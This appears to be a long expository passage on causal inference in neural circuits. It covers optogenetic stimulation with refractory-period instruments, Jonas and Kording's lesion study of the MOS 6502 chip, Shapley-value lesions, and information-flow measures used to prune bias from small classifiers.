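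In *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, Morrison and Young (2025) also use the wiring to decide which connections may exist. Their model contains 15 neurons that control movement and receives the recorded activity of 112 others as input. They estimated the sign and strength of the synapses by regression on 22 recordings. The model switches between forward and backward movement much as real worms do. But the fitted strengths are still observational, and the recordings lacked two classes of neuron with strong connections to the 15, PVC and DVA. If these drive several of the 15, the regression could attribute their influence to the wrong neurons.

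Simulated stimulation does not guarantee causal edges either. In *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, Sar, Patton and colleagues (2026) stimulated neurons in a model of 279 cells and linked those whose voltages rose and fell together. They found that electrical synapses largely determine which neurons form a community, and that movement circuits stay mostly within particular communities while sensory circuits spread across several. The links show coordination rather than influence, because the stimulated neuron is a common cause of activity in all the cells that respond to it.

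A wiring diagram shows where signals can pass through synapses, but not how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. A modeller has to get that information from other sources, so the diagram alone is not enough to map how neurons influence one another. For this reason, *Connectomes* (2026) describes a simulation built on such a diagram as a twin of the wiring, not of the living brain.

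### When the light reaches two neurons

Randi and colleagues used a laser that could target single cells. In mammals, this technique requires holding the animal's head still, so it does not suit animals that move freely. A common alternative is to shine light through an optical fibre, which activates many neurons at once.

In *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics*, Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues (2023) calculate how far the effect of light stimulation spreads. Light intensity falls roughly with the square of the distance from the fibre, while the number of neurons at a given distance grows with its square. The current in each neuron falls more slowly than the light intensity, so the neurons' combined activation increases with distance, and is greater half a millimetre from the fibre than a tenth of a millimetre away.

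They then simulated three neurons, A, B and C. Light drives A and B, and only B drives C. Suppose that C fires with probability 0.1 on its own and 0.6 if B has just fired, so B's true effect is 0.5 and A's is 0. A pulse of light makes A and B each fire 60 percent of the time, and neither fires without it. C then fires after 40 percent of pulses, compared with 10 percent of the time without light.

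Because the light sometimes fails, the change in C understates the effect of a spike. The Wald ratio corrects for this by dividing the change in the outcome by the change in the supposed cause. For A, it is

[P(C | light) − P(C | no light)] / [P(A | light) − P(A | no light)] = (0.4 − 0.1) / (0.6 − 0) = 0.5

The calculation for B uses the same numbers and also gives 0.5, which is correct. The answer for A is wrong, even though the experimenter controlled the light completely. If the light had reached only A, C would have stayed at 10 percent and the ratio would have been 0.

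The light serves as an instrumental variable, a source of random variation that affects the outcome only through the cause under study. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes random stimulation as the instrument for a causal map of the fly's brain, provided it directly affects only one neuron's activity. If an intervention directly affects several neurons, researchers can't tell which one caused a response unless something else makes those neurons vary separately. The same ambiguity arises when researchers patch many components of a language model at once.

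### Using the moments when a neuron cannot fire

One response is to use only the trials with light and compare those in which A fired with those in which it didn't. The standard estimate is E[Y | X = 1] − E[Y | X = 0], where X indicates whether A fired and Y whether C fired afterwards. This is equivalent to an ordinary regression of Y on X.

The estimate is wrong if the network drifts between busy and quiet states. Suppose the two states are equally common, and that light makes A and B each fire 80 percent of the time in a busy state and 40 percent in a quiet one. A spike in A then makes a busy state more likely, and therefore a spike in B more likely too. B fires in 67 percent of the trials in which A fires and 50 percent of those in which A doesn't. C therefore fires in 43 percent and 35 percent of these trials, respectively, so the estimated effect of A on C is 0.08. In the simulation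 by Lepperød and colleagues, both this estimate and the usual analysis of correlations between spikes falsely linked A to C.

Their solution uses the refractory period, the few milliseconds after a spike in which a neuron cannot fire again. If A happens to have fired just before the pulse, the light cannot activate it, but B responds as usual. Nature has in effect removed A from that trial. Call a neuron refractory if it fired in the two milliseconds before the pulse, and ready if it did not. Counting only trials with light, the Wald ratio for A becomes

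[P(C | A ready) − P(C | A refractory)] / [P(A | A ready) − P(A | A refractory)]

If these moments are random, C fires after 40 percent of pulses whether or not A is refractory, so A's effect is (0.4 − 0.4) / (0.6 − 0) = 0. When B is refractory, C fires after 10 percent of pulses, so B's effect is (0.4 − 0.1) / (0.6 − 0) = 0.5.

| Estimate | Effect of A on C | Effect of B on C |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 0.5 |
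| Light as the instrument | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Trials with a spike minus trials without | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Refractory period as the instrument | 0 | 0.5 |

The worm atlas has a mild version of the problem described in the third row. Randi and colleagues discarded stimulations that failed to activate the target neuron. If a worm's internal state affects both whether the target responds and how active other neurons are, the remaining trials are not a random sample.

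### Correcting for the state of the network

Neurons fire more often when the network is busy, so refractory moments are not perfectly random. Trials in which A is refractory therefore include more busy states, in which C is also more active. In the simulation by Lepperød and colleagues, the refractory method estimated B's effect correctly but gave A a slightly negative effect.

Difference in differences, another method from economics, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose C fires after 44 percent of pulses when A is refractory and 41 percent when it is not. The Wald ratio is (0.41 − 0.44) / 0.6, or −0.05. In the two milliseconds before this response window, C had already fired in 13 percent of the first group of trials and 10 percent of the second. Its firing rose by 31 percentage points in both groups, so the corrected numerator is

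(0.41 − 0.10) − (0.44 − 0.13) = 0

and A's estimated effect is zero. (The published formula makes a similar subtraction in the denominator, which does not matter when the numerator is zero.) With this correction, the simulation gave a positive effect for B and approximately none for A.

The combined method needs several assumptions:

- **Relevance.** Being refractory must change whether the neuron responds to light. This holds almost by definition.
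- **Exclusion.** Being refractory must affect C only by preventing that response. The earlier spike could violate this, because it may itself still be influencing C. In the simulations a spike affects its targets for five milliseconds, long enough to overlap with the window in which the researchers measure C.
- **Independence.** The refractory moments and C's activity must not share a cause. Busy states violate this, which is why the correction is necessary.
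- **Parallel trends.** Without an effect from A, C's firing would have to change equally in both groups of trials. This fails if B responds more strongly to light in busy states, since C would then rise more in the group with more of them.

The Wald ratio also requires that the effect is linear, that it is the same in every trial, or that the instrument only ever affects the response in one direction, meaning that being refractory never makes a neuron more likely to respond to the light.

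### Errors in larger networks

Lepperød and colleagues then simulated networks of hundreds of neurons, usually stimulating five. Across 480 networks of different sizes and strengths, the combined method had significantly lower errors on excitatory connections than ordinary regression, regression with difference in differences, or spike correlations. It was also generally better at distinguishing real connections from absent ones. Its advantage shrank when strong shared input drove the whole network.

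A low average error can be misleading here. As the shared excitation increased, the correlation method's error appeared to fall, but only because all its estimates were moving towards zero. It remained the worst of the methods at telling real connections from absent ones.

For inhibitory connections, regression with difference in differences had the lowest error, and the refractory method was the worst at detecting whether a connection existed. An inhibitory neuron can only prevent a spike that would otherwise have happened, and neurons are silent most of the time, so few trials provide any information.

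Stimulating more neurons increased the errors. With a realistic spread of light and a strong pulse, almost every neuron fired about 90 percent of the time. Spike correlations and regression with difference in differences then largely reflected how readily a neuron responded to the light rather than how strongly it was connected. According to Lepperød and colleagues, weaker light would not solve this because the network would still be a confounder and there would be fewer responses to analyse.

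The refractory method also needs about a million pulses for its estimates to settle. At the simulated average of one every 50 milliseconds, that is about 14 hours of stimulation. The worm atlas used at most about 9,000 pulses, one every 30 seconds. The method could not be applied directly to the worm either, because most of the worm's neurons respond in a graded way instead of firing distinct spikes.

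Lepperød and colleagues knew of no recordings from neurons with known connections that they could use to test their method. They recommend trying it first on a cluster of about ten stimulated neurons, ideally in an experiment that also measures the true connections by stimulating cells one at a time.

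## Granger causality and lesions applied to a microprocessor

Neuroscientists seldom have a known network to check their maps against, but engineers know every connection in a computer chip. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied standard neuroscience methods, including Granger causality and lesions, to a chip from 1975 and compared the results with its known design.

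The chip was the MOS 6502, which powered the Apple I and the Commodore 64. An almost identical version ran Atari's games console. The Visual6502 group had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and traced the connections between 3,510 transistors. A simulation built from this work runs the original games and gives the state of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording used Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's "behaviours", and simulated ten seconds of each with nobody playing.

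In all three games, the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other circuits on or off. These circuits do arithmetic or move numbers between one-byte stores called registers. One register, the accumulator, receives the results of arithmetic. Separate status bits record facts such as whether the last result was zero. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would lead an analyst to a description like this.

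### Granger causality between five regions

An electrode in a brain often picks up the combined activity of many cells. Jonas and Kording imitated this by adding up the switching of all the transistors around a chosen point, giving more weight to the nearest ones, and smoothing the result over time. They did this for five regions: two parts of the decoder, the status bits, part of the registers and part of the accumulator. For each game they took 100 one-millisecond stretches. They then tested whether the last 20 values of one region's signal helped predict another's, given the pasts of all the other regions.

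| Link | Granger graph | Actual chip |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder to status bits | Present | Present |
| Decoder to registers | Present | Present |
| Registers to accumulator | Present | Present |
| Between the two parts of the decoder | Present in Donkey Kong | Absent |
| Accumulator to registers | Absent in Pitfall | Present |

Five regions allow 20 arrows per game, but Jonas and Kording discuss only a few of them, so the study does not provide an error rate. The graph does contain both a false link and a missing one.

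A confounder probably explains the false link. Both parts of the decoder receive the same instruction and the same clock signal, and neither source was among the five regions. When Jonas and Kording analysed all the transistors together, one of the main patterns they found closely followed the clock.

The missing link may be due to the program. The wiring is the same in every game, so differences between the graphs must come from what the programs do or from chance. If Pitfall seldom moved numbers from the accumulator to the other registers during the tenth of a second analysed, the recordings would contain little trace of that connection.

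Recording single transistors would not necessarily fix the graph. One output of a one-bit adder is the exclusive-or of its inputs, a relation that linear Granger causality missed entirely in the coin-flip systems. The chip is also deterministic, which Jonas and Kording list as one reason it should be easier to analyse than a brain. But when one part exactly copies another, any method that conditions on other parts can miss real links.

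### Forcing each transistor on

Jonas and Kording then intervened on the transistors one at a time, which they called lesioning. They forced each transistor's input high, which left it permanently on rather than removing it, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
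| One | 186 | 5% |
| None | 1,565 | 45% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

No confounder can explain these failures, because the simulation runs the same way every time and the experimenters changed only one transistor. The change itself stopped the game from starting. A game that still starts is weaker evidence, because forcing on a transistor that is already on throughout the start-up changes nothing, even if the game needs that transistor to start. Some of the 1,565 transistors that can be stuck on without stopping a game may therefore still be essential.

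This map also differs from the Granger graph in that it links transistors to games. It gives each transistor's total effect on a game but does not show which other parts of the chip the transistor influences. To test the false link in the decoder by intervention, an experimenter would have to change one part of the decoder and watch the other.

### Why no transistor belongs to one game

A "Donkey Kong transistor", one that stops only that game when disabled, carries out a simple function that is not specific to any game, according to Jonas and Kording's *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* Both the 2016 preprint and the published version therefore call the finding of such transistors "grossly misleading". The preprint raises the idea that they are "uniquely responsible" for a game, while the published version has "uniquely necessary".

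Suppose a transistor belongs to a circuit that shifts a number's digits one place to the right, and that of three games, only Donkey Kong shifts a number before drawing its first frame. Forcing the transistor on will stop Donkey Kong and leave the other two games working. This correctly shows that Donkey Kong needs the transistor, but it would be wrong to call it a "Donkey Kong transistor", because any other program that needs the same operation would fail too.

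*What do neural nets and quantum theory tell us about mind* recounts a story that the neuroscientist Charles Gross used to warn students about this mistake. Someone pulls a tube out of a radio, the radio whines, and the tube becomes known as "the whine center".

The number of apparently specialised transistors depends on which behaviours the experimenters test. If Jonas and Kording had tested only Donkey Kong, at least 1,560 transistors would have seemed specific to it. Testing a fourth game could shorten but not lengthen the list of transistors whose removal stops only Donkey Kong. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) recommends following up any insight from an analysis with an experiment that tests it, and here another game would be an easy check.

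Whether a game starts is also a coarse measure, because a fault in the decoder and a fault in the adder can both leave the screen blank. Three yes-or-no results can sort the transistors into only eight groups, and 89 percent fall into two of them. The experiment therefore gives at most about 1.7 bits of information per transistor.

Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. Suppose it only adds random pairs of eight-digit binary numbers, and the experimenter compares each answer with the correct sum. The digits of a binary number stand for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, so different faults produce different errors:

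| Fault | Error | Share of sums affected |
|---|---|---|
| The output for the 8s digit is stuck at 0 | 8 too low | 50% |
| The carry from the 8s to the 16s is stuck at 0 | 16 too low | 47% |

In a game, either fault might prevent the first frame from appearing, but here the size of the error indicates what the faulty part does.

### Choosing what to remove

The transistor is also too small a unit for this purpose. Addition requires many transistors in a particular arrangement. Engineers describe the chip in terms of larger parts such as registers and adders.

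Lesions to larger parts can give more recognisable results. In the thought experiment *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist examines computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that all those with faulty displays have damaged video cards. This correctly identifies a part that the display needs but does not explain how the card produces a picture.

Removing a single connection instead of a whole neuron can even reverse a result. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a network of 19 neurons to play Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. Removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections made little difference, but removing only its connection to itself did more damage than removing any other connection.

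Neuron 0 stands for the action "do nothing". One of the network's inputs excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Without the inhibition, neuron 0 overwhelms the other actions and the player freezes. Removing the exciting input as well, or removing the whole neuron, prevents the freeze.

Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore also removed parts in many combinations and calculated each part's Shapley value, which is the average change in performance when that part joins those before it in a random order. A simplified version of the two connections shows how this result differs from that of removing one part at a time. In this version, performance is 1 if the network plays normally and 0 if it freezes.

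| Connections present | Performance |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Inhibition only | 1 |
| Excitation only | 0 |
| Neither | 1 |

Removing one connection at a time from the intact network suggests that the inhibition matters and the excitation does not. In the Shapley calculation, adding the inhibition first changes nothing, and adding it second raises performance by 1, so its value is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. Adding the excitation first lowers performance by 1, and adding it second changes nothing, so its value is −0.5. The values of the real connections had the same signs, and neuron 0 had the highest value of any neuron.

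Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single removal changed the correlations between neurons. Removals that changed the correlations more tended to lower the score more, but the size of these changes was unrelated to the Shapley values. An analyst could easily have taken the agreement between correlation changes and score drops as confirmation of a misleading ranking.

Fakhar and Hilgetag still could not tell from the Shapley values what the parts computed. They used the values to decide where to look, then found the mechanism by watching the neurons' activity with and without the critical connection. They also knew which action neuron 0 stood for, whereas the analyst Jonas and Kording imagined would not have known what a transistor stood for.

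### Objections from neuroscientists

According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, some of the audience loved the work when Jonas presented it at a workshop, and others accused him of attacking a straw man. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains vary in their responses, have backup circuits and rewire themselves as they learn. Sejnowski also said that in a brain "the software is the hardware", whereas a microprocessor can run any number of programs.

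This last difference matters for the lesion result because no transistor could be specialised for Donkey Kong or Pitfall, which differ only in the programs the chip reads. Learning changes the brain's own connections, so a brain region could be specialised for a behaviour. A trained artificial network is more like a brain in this respect, because it stores what it has learned in its connection strengths. But a lesion that abolishes only one of the tested behaviours would look the same whether the part was specialised for that behaviour or did a general job that the other tested behaviours didn't need. Backup circuits also make lesions harder to interpret, as in the earlier example of two exact copies.

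*From Action to Cognition* argues that lesion studies have contributed mainly by showing which mental functions can fail separately, rather than by finding specialised areas. By that more modest standard, the chip study was informative. Disabling any one of 386 transistors stopped only one or two of the three games, which shows that the games do not all depend on the same circuits.

In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues object to the choice of behaviour. They consider ten seconds of a game with no player only a fragment of activity, and they doubt that recording a full game would help unless the researchers had a hypothesis to test. As an engineer might, they would first work out what the game requires, such as moving characters, keeping score and responding to the joystick, and only then ask how the chip does these things.

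This approach would probably explain much about the game's program. It seems less likely to reveal the cycle of fetching and decoding instructions, which is the same for every program the chip runs. Krakauer and colleagues argue more convincingly that knowing how to change a behaviour is different from understanding it. Jonas agrees, and told Science News that there is an "incredibly vast" gap between knowing that a broken transistor stops a game and understanding how that transistor helps to compute.

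### Attempts with better experiments or more prior knowledge

As a remedy, Jonas and Kording propose controlling exactly which code the chip runs during a lesion. Korb (2012), in *A Cross-Layer Analysis of Error Impact on the Instruction Execution*, had already used single instructions rather than games to study the effects of errors in a 6502. Jonas and Kording also propose searching for parts that analysts expect to find, such as adders.

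*Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists* (2023) describes a tool that does this using only a circuit's wiring. It looks for carry chains, the rows of elements that pass a carry from one digit to the next. The tool found the arithmetic unit of a simple 8-bit microprocessor, but on two other processors it drew boundaries that did not match the arithmetic unit. Once the researchers supplied the correct boundary, they could identify what the unit did. A commentary on the chip study, Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, points out that nobody knows what the corresponding modules of a brain are, or whether a brain can be divided this way.

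AI agents have tried to work out how circuits function by choosing inputs and watching outputs, without seeing inside. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents experiment on a circuit through its pins and then build a replacement. Over 648 trials, the replacements passed an average of 28.3 percent of the tests. The average rose only to 31.8 percent when the agents received guidance about what the circuit does. In *HWRE-Bench* (2026), an agent with only a runnable model of a chip passed an auditing task in 5 of 14 valid attempts.

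A perfect replacement for a neural circuit might work differently from the original. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) therefore requires an account of both the circuit's inputs and outputs and how it computes its function. The definition relies on minimal interventions to rule out replacing the whole circuit with another that behaves as desired.

*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) concludes that the chip study had enough data but lacked a prior theory of which structures do which jobs. The carry-chain tool supports this, since it succeeded by looking for a known structure. Guidance helped only slightly in ChiProgramBench, which suggests that knowing what a circuit is for is not enough, at least for an agent that cannot look inside it.

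## Predicting the effect of pruning a small classifier

The Granger graph and the lesion map of the microprocessor had different nodes, so nobody could compare them edge by edge. In *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021) made that kind of comparison in small artificial networks. They measured how much information each connection carried while the network ran undisturbed, then cut the connection and measured the change in the output.

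Venkatesh and colleagues had in mind the brain's reward circuit, where surgeons have begun to implant electrodes to treat conditions such as depression and addiction. Ideally, surgeons would correct one harmful bias without disturbing the circuit's other functions. Simultaneous recordings from the whole circuit are rare, so the researchers studied classifiers trained on biased data instead. Such a classifier carries useful information about the correct answer, but it may also carry unwanted information about a protected attribute, such as a person's sex.

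### Information about a particular message

Granger causality and transfer entropy measure how much one time series helps predict another, but not what the information is about. In *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020) instead start from a message M, which can be any variable of interest, and look for the parts of the network that carry information about it.

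Testing whether a unit's activity X shares information with the message M, I(M;X) > 0, can miss units that carry the message jointly. Suppose M and Z are independent coin flips, one unit outputs M ⊕ Z (exclusive-or), another outputs Z, and a unit in the next layer combines the two to recover M. Neither output alone reveals anything about M, so the message seems to vanish from the network and then reappear. Venkatesh and colleagues want a definition of information flow under which, if no unit carries information about M at one step, no unit can carry it later.

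Conditioning on other units in the same layer solves the problem, provided the analyst conditions on the right ones.

| Outputs of the layer | No conditioning | One other unit | All other units | Some set of other units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M ⊕ Z and Z | Missed | Found | Found | Found |
| M ⊕ Z₁ ⊕ Z₂, Z₁ and Z₂ | Missed | Missed | Found | Found |
| M ⊕ Z twice and Z twice | Missed | Found | Missed | Found |

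With two noise bits, an observer has to know both before the mixture reveals M. When every output has a duplicate, the other units already supply everything that any one unit could add. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore say that a unit has M-information flow if there is at least one set S of other units in its layer, possibly empty, for which

I(M; X | S) > 0

The definition thus includes synergy, the information that units provide only in combination.

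### An unbroken path from input to output

Venkatesh and colleagues prove that if a network's output depends on M, then at least one path leads from the input to that output with M-information flow on every connection. The proof shows that the absence of such a path would lead to a contradiction:

1. Suppose there is no such path. Draw a boundary around all the units that a path with M-information flow reaches from the input. The connections that leave this region carry no M-information flow.
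2. The earliest unit outside the boundary receives input only through those connections. A set of connections can carry information about M only if at least one of its members has M-information flow. The unit's inputs are therefore jointly independent of M, and so is its output.
3. Units one step later receive only connections that cross the boundary and outputs already known to be independent of M, so their outputs are independent of M too.
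4. Repeating this argument eventually reaches the network's output, which would then have to be independent of M. But the output does depend on M.

The path may differ from the route by which M influenced the output. In the exclusive-or example, the unit that outputs Z has M-information flow even though Z is not computed from M. Venkatesh and colleagues call such a unit an orphan because information about M flows out of it but not into it.

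No amount of data would remove this oddity. M ⊕ Z and Z are both fair coin flips, and M is 1 exactly when they differ, so swapping M ⊕ Z and Z leaves every probability the same. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover use this symmetry in *How else can we define Information Flow in Neural Circuits?* to prove that any observational measure that guarantees an unbroken path will sometimes mark connections that the message does not influence. An experimenter could tell M ⊕ Z from Z by rerunning the network with M flipped and Z unchanged, since M ⊕ Z would flip.

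Marking Z is right for pruning, however, because cutting the connection that carries Z leaves the next layer with only M ⊕ Z, from which it can no longer recover the message. Changing M shows which connections the message influences, while cutting a connection shows whether the output needs it, and the two tests can give different results for the same connection.

The definition can also miss a connection that the output depends on. Suppose one unit outputs M ⊕ Z and the only other unit in its layer outputs a value that encodes both M and Z. The first unit's output has no M-information flow, because it reveals nothing about M on its own and adds nothing once the other unit's output is known. But if the other unit's successor passes on only Z, M can't be recovered without M ⊕ Z. An unbroken path of M-information flow still exists, but it runs through the unit that passes on Z. Venkatesh and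 colleagues consider this case very unlikely in practice. They propose conditioning on functions of the other outputs (here, the part that encodes Z), although there are too many possible functions to test them all.

### From yes or no to an amount

To compare connections, Venkatesh and colleagues needed a size for the flow as well as a test for its presence. They take the largest value over all the sets S:

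F(unit) = max over S of I(M; X | S)

In an artificial network, a unit sends the same activation along all its outgoing connections, and each connection multiplies it by a weight w. They therefore define the flow along a connection as

F(connection) = |w| × F(unit)

A unit with a flow of 0.5 bits and outgoing weights of 2 and −0.1 would have flows of 1 and 0.05 on those two connections. Venkatesh and colleagues admit that this step is heuristic. They reason that a larger weight gives the unit more influence on the unit that receives its signal.

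Mutual information is hard to estimate from data, so they trained a separate classifier to guess M from the activations. If M is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and the classifier is right on a fraction a of new examples, then Fano's inequality gives a lower bound:

I(M;X) ≥ 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

An accuracy of 75 percent guarantees at least 0.19 bits of information, and 90 percent guarantees at least 0.53. The bound is zero at 50 percent. A better classifier can raise the bound, because the activations may contain information that a weaker classifier doesn't use.

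For the conditional version, they subtract one estimate from another:

I(M; X | S) = I(M; X and S together) − I(M; S)

The difference between two lower bounds is not a lower bound. Suppose X only repeats S, so the true difference is zero, but the classifier happens to reach 80 percent accuracy with both and 75 percent with S alone. The estimate is then 0.28 − 0.19 = 0.09 bits. Venkatesh and colleagues set negative differences to zero, and taking the maximum over many sets tends to select estimates that are too high by chance.

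The number of possible sets to condition on also doubles with every unit added to a layer. A unit has 4 such sets in a layer of three and 32 in a layer of six, and it would have about 6 × 10²⁹ in a layer of 100.

### Flow without effect, and effect without flow

Before running any experiments, Venkatesh and colleagues gave two counterexamples to the idea that flow must predict the effect of an intervention.

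In one example, a unit holds a perfect copy of the message, but all its outgoing weights are zero. Its flow is 1 bit, yet removing it changes nothing. Multiplying the flow by the weight fixes this case, since the flow along each outgoing connection becomes zero. But if the unit connects with a weight of 2 to a second unit whose outgoing weights are all zero, that connection has a flow of 2 and still has no effect on the output.

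The other counterexample is a gate. Suppose M is 0 or 1 with equal probability, an independent variable W is 0 or −2 with equal probability, and a unit in the next layer outputs

max(0, M + W)

When W is 0, the output equals M. When W is −2, the output is 0 regardless of M. The unit that holds W has no M-information flow, because W is independent of M, even given the other values in the layer. But pruning W raises the information the output carries about M from 0.31 bits to the full 1 bit. If M were a protected attribute, pruning this unit would make the classifier more biased, even though the unit has no bias flow.

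M-information flow measures what the units in a layer hold jointly, but the effect of pruning also depends on how later layers use it. In the exclusive-or example, the analyst could detect that Z mattered because the layer already contained the mixture M ⊕ Z. Here, M and W are not combined until the next layer.

Duplicate units also cause a mismatch between information flow and the effect of pruning. Suppose two units both copy M and the next unit adds their outputs. Each copy has a flow of 1 bit, because the maximum that defines flow includes the case with no conditioning. Pruning either copy still leaves the next unit with 1 bit of information about M.

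| Unit pruned | Its flow | Information about M in the output, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of M that leads nowhere | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| The gate W | 0 | 0.31 bits | 1 bit |
| One of two copies of M | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Since no theorem connects flow with the effect of pruning, Venkatesh and colleagues tested the connection in trained networks.

### Cutting one connection at a time

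They used three sources of data and trained 100 networks for each combination of data and network design, each starting from different random weights. They used half of each data set for training and the other half to measure flows and the effects of pruning.

- **Synthetic data.** The network had to predict a label from three features. Two of them carried information about the label in one group of examples but only noise in the other group, so the network's answers could reveal which group an example came from. The network had three inputs, one hidden layer of three units and two outputs.
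- **Census data.** The network had to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, using records from the 1994 US census, and the protected attribute was sex. The researchers sampled the records so that two-thirds of the men but only one-third of the women had high incomes. They used a network of the same size as for the synthetic data, and a larger one with five inputs and two hidden layers of three.
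- **Handwritten digits (MNIST).** The network had to distinguish 4s and 9s from 5s and 8s. The "protected attribute" was whether the digit was odd or even, and one digit in each pair was twice as common as the other. This network had 784 inputs and five hidden layers of six units.

For every connection, they measured accuracy flow (information about the correct label) and bias flow (information about the protected attribute). They then set only that connection's weight to zero and recorded how the network's accuracy and bias changed. The table gives the correlations between flow and change. Negative values mean that removing connections with larger flows tended to reduce accuracy or bias more.

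| Network | Connections leaving | Accuracy flow and change in accuracy | Bias flow and change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Inputs | −0.35 | −0.47 |
| | Hidden layer | −0.20 | −0.03 |
| Census, small | Inputs | −0.77 | −0.52 |
| | Hidden layer | −0.11 | −0.18 |
| Census, larger | Inputs | −0.57 | −0.62 |
| | Hidden layer 1 | −0.51 | −0.48 |
| | Hidden layer 2 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| MNIST | Hidden layer 1 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
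| | Hidden layer 2 | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| | Hidden layer 3 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| | Hidden layer 4 | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| | Hidden layer 5 | +0.03 | +0.12 |

Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight line explains. Among connections leaving the inputs of the small census network, flow explains 59 percent of the variation in how cutting a connection affects accuracy. In the MNIST network, flow always explains less than 4 percent of the variation. In that network's last layer, cutting connections with larger bias flows even tended to reduce bias less than cutting those with smaller ones.

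Many of the weak correlations are statistically significant mostly because there is so much data. The 100 MNIST networks have 3,600 connections between the first and second hidden layers, so a correlation of −0.12 has a p-value of about 10⁻¹³ even though flow explains only about 1 percent of the variation.

Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that the last layer does badly in every network because the classifier has two output units for one yes-or-no answer, so cutting a connection to one leaves the other intact. For MNIST, they suggest that no single connection matters much in such a large network. These networks are large only compared with the others, however. They analysed 156 connections in each MNIST network, whereas GPT-2 small has tens of thousands.

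The MNIST analysis also differed from the others in how it measured information flow. To save computation, it left out the connections from the 784 inputs, although connections from the inputs usually gave the strongest correlations in the other networks. It also used a faster estimate of information that relies on correlations and treats the data as Gaussian. That estimate took under two minutes on the synthetic and census data, compared with more than eleven hours for the full synthetic analysis using classifiers, but it failed on the synthetic data, where the relationships are nonlinear. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the network's size on the decline from the effect of the measurement. The larger census network offers some evidence that the missing input connections aren't the only cause, since connections between its two hidden layers still had correlations of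 about −0.5.

### Removing bias while keeping accuracy

An engineer or surgeon would want to reduce bias flow while preserving accuracy flow. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore ranked units by the ratio of bias flow to accuracy flow and gradually reduced the outgoing weights of the highest-ranked units. They did the same for single connections, ranked by this ratio multiplied by the size of the weight, and for whole paths from input to output, ranked by each path's weakest connection.

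On the synthetic data, this reduced bias by almost 10 percentage points on average and lowered accuracy by only 2 points. Bias here means how often an observer could correctly guess the protected attribute from the network's answer, and 50 percent means no bias.

Pruning has the best chance of reducing bias without reducing accuracy on the synthetic data, where the correct label is independent of the protected attribute by design, so a perfect classifier would have no bias. In the census data, a perfect classifier would still let an observer guess a person's sex correctly two-thirds of the time, and the same holds for odd and even digits in MNIST. The MNIST networks were about 98 percent accurate with a bias of about 65 percent, so pruning could remove their bias only by making them less accurate.

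As a control, the researchers reversed the ranking and pruned the parts with the most accuracy flow relative to bias flow. In the synthetic network, accuracy held steady at first and then fell, while bias rose. They suspect that other, more biased parts of the network compensated for the pruned ones. In the census networks, accuracy fell quickly and bias rose only modestly.

In the small census network, pruning randomly chosen units or connections gave a worse trade-off between bias and accuracy than pruning the same number by the ratio of bias flow to accuracy flow, but a better one than pruning by the reversed ranking. This is good evidence that ranking by this ratio provides useful information, though it comes from a single small network and from the faster estimate of information.

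In the MNIST network, flow barely predicted the effect of cutting a single connection. Pruning by the ranking still produced trade-offs like those on the other data, but it required removing more units, connections or paths. Removing several parts at once may reveal a tendency too weak to see one connection at a time.

### How much the weights contribute

The edge measure uses the connection's weight as well as recorded activations, so it is not purely observational. To calculate it in a brain, an analyst would need the strength of each synapse in addition to recordings of neural activity.

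The weight is also what pruning changes. Cutting a connection with a weight near zero does almost nothing, so weights alone should predict some of the effect. In the small networks, each input feeds three hidden units. Those three connections have the same F(unit) because they start from the same unit, so any difference in flow among them comes entirely from their weights. Venkatesh and colleagues do not report how well weights alone would have predicted the effect of pruning, so we can't tell from their correlations how much the recordings added.

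The tests on whole units are more informative about observation, because a unit's ratio of bias flow to accuracy flow contains no weights. In the small census network, choosing units by this ratio worked better than choosing them at random. Pruning whole units also gave better trade-offs than pruning connections in the census networks. Observation therefore helped to choose which units to weaken, though a map of causal edges would provide more than this.

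Venkatesh and colleagues answer their title's question "in the affirmative". Their results support that answer if "suggest" means improving the odds of choosing a good target in a small network, but not if it means predicting the result of cutting a particular connection, least of all in the MNIST network. The authors note that the suggested interventions vary widely in how well they work, and they warn against using the method to make real systems fair. They add that methods that train a network to be fair would probably achieve better trade-offs but would not show which connections to edit.

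Even a modest improvement could be useful in neuroscience, where experimenters usually stimulate only a few sites and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of sites. However, the pruning experiments used noiseless measurements of every unit in a layer, which no brain recording provides.

### Recurrent networks and larger image classifiers

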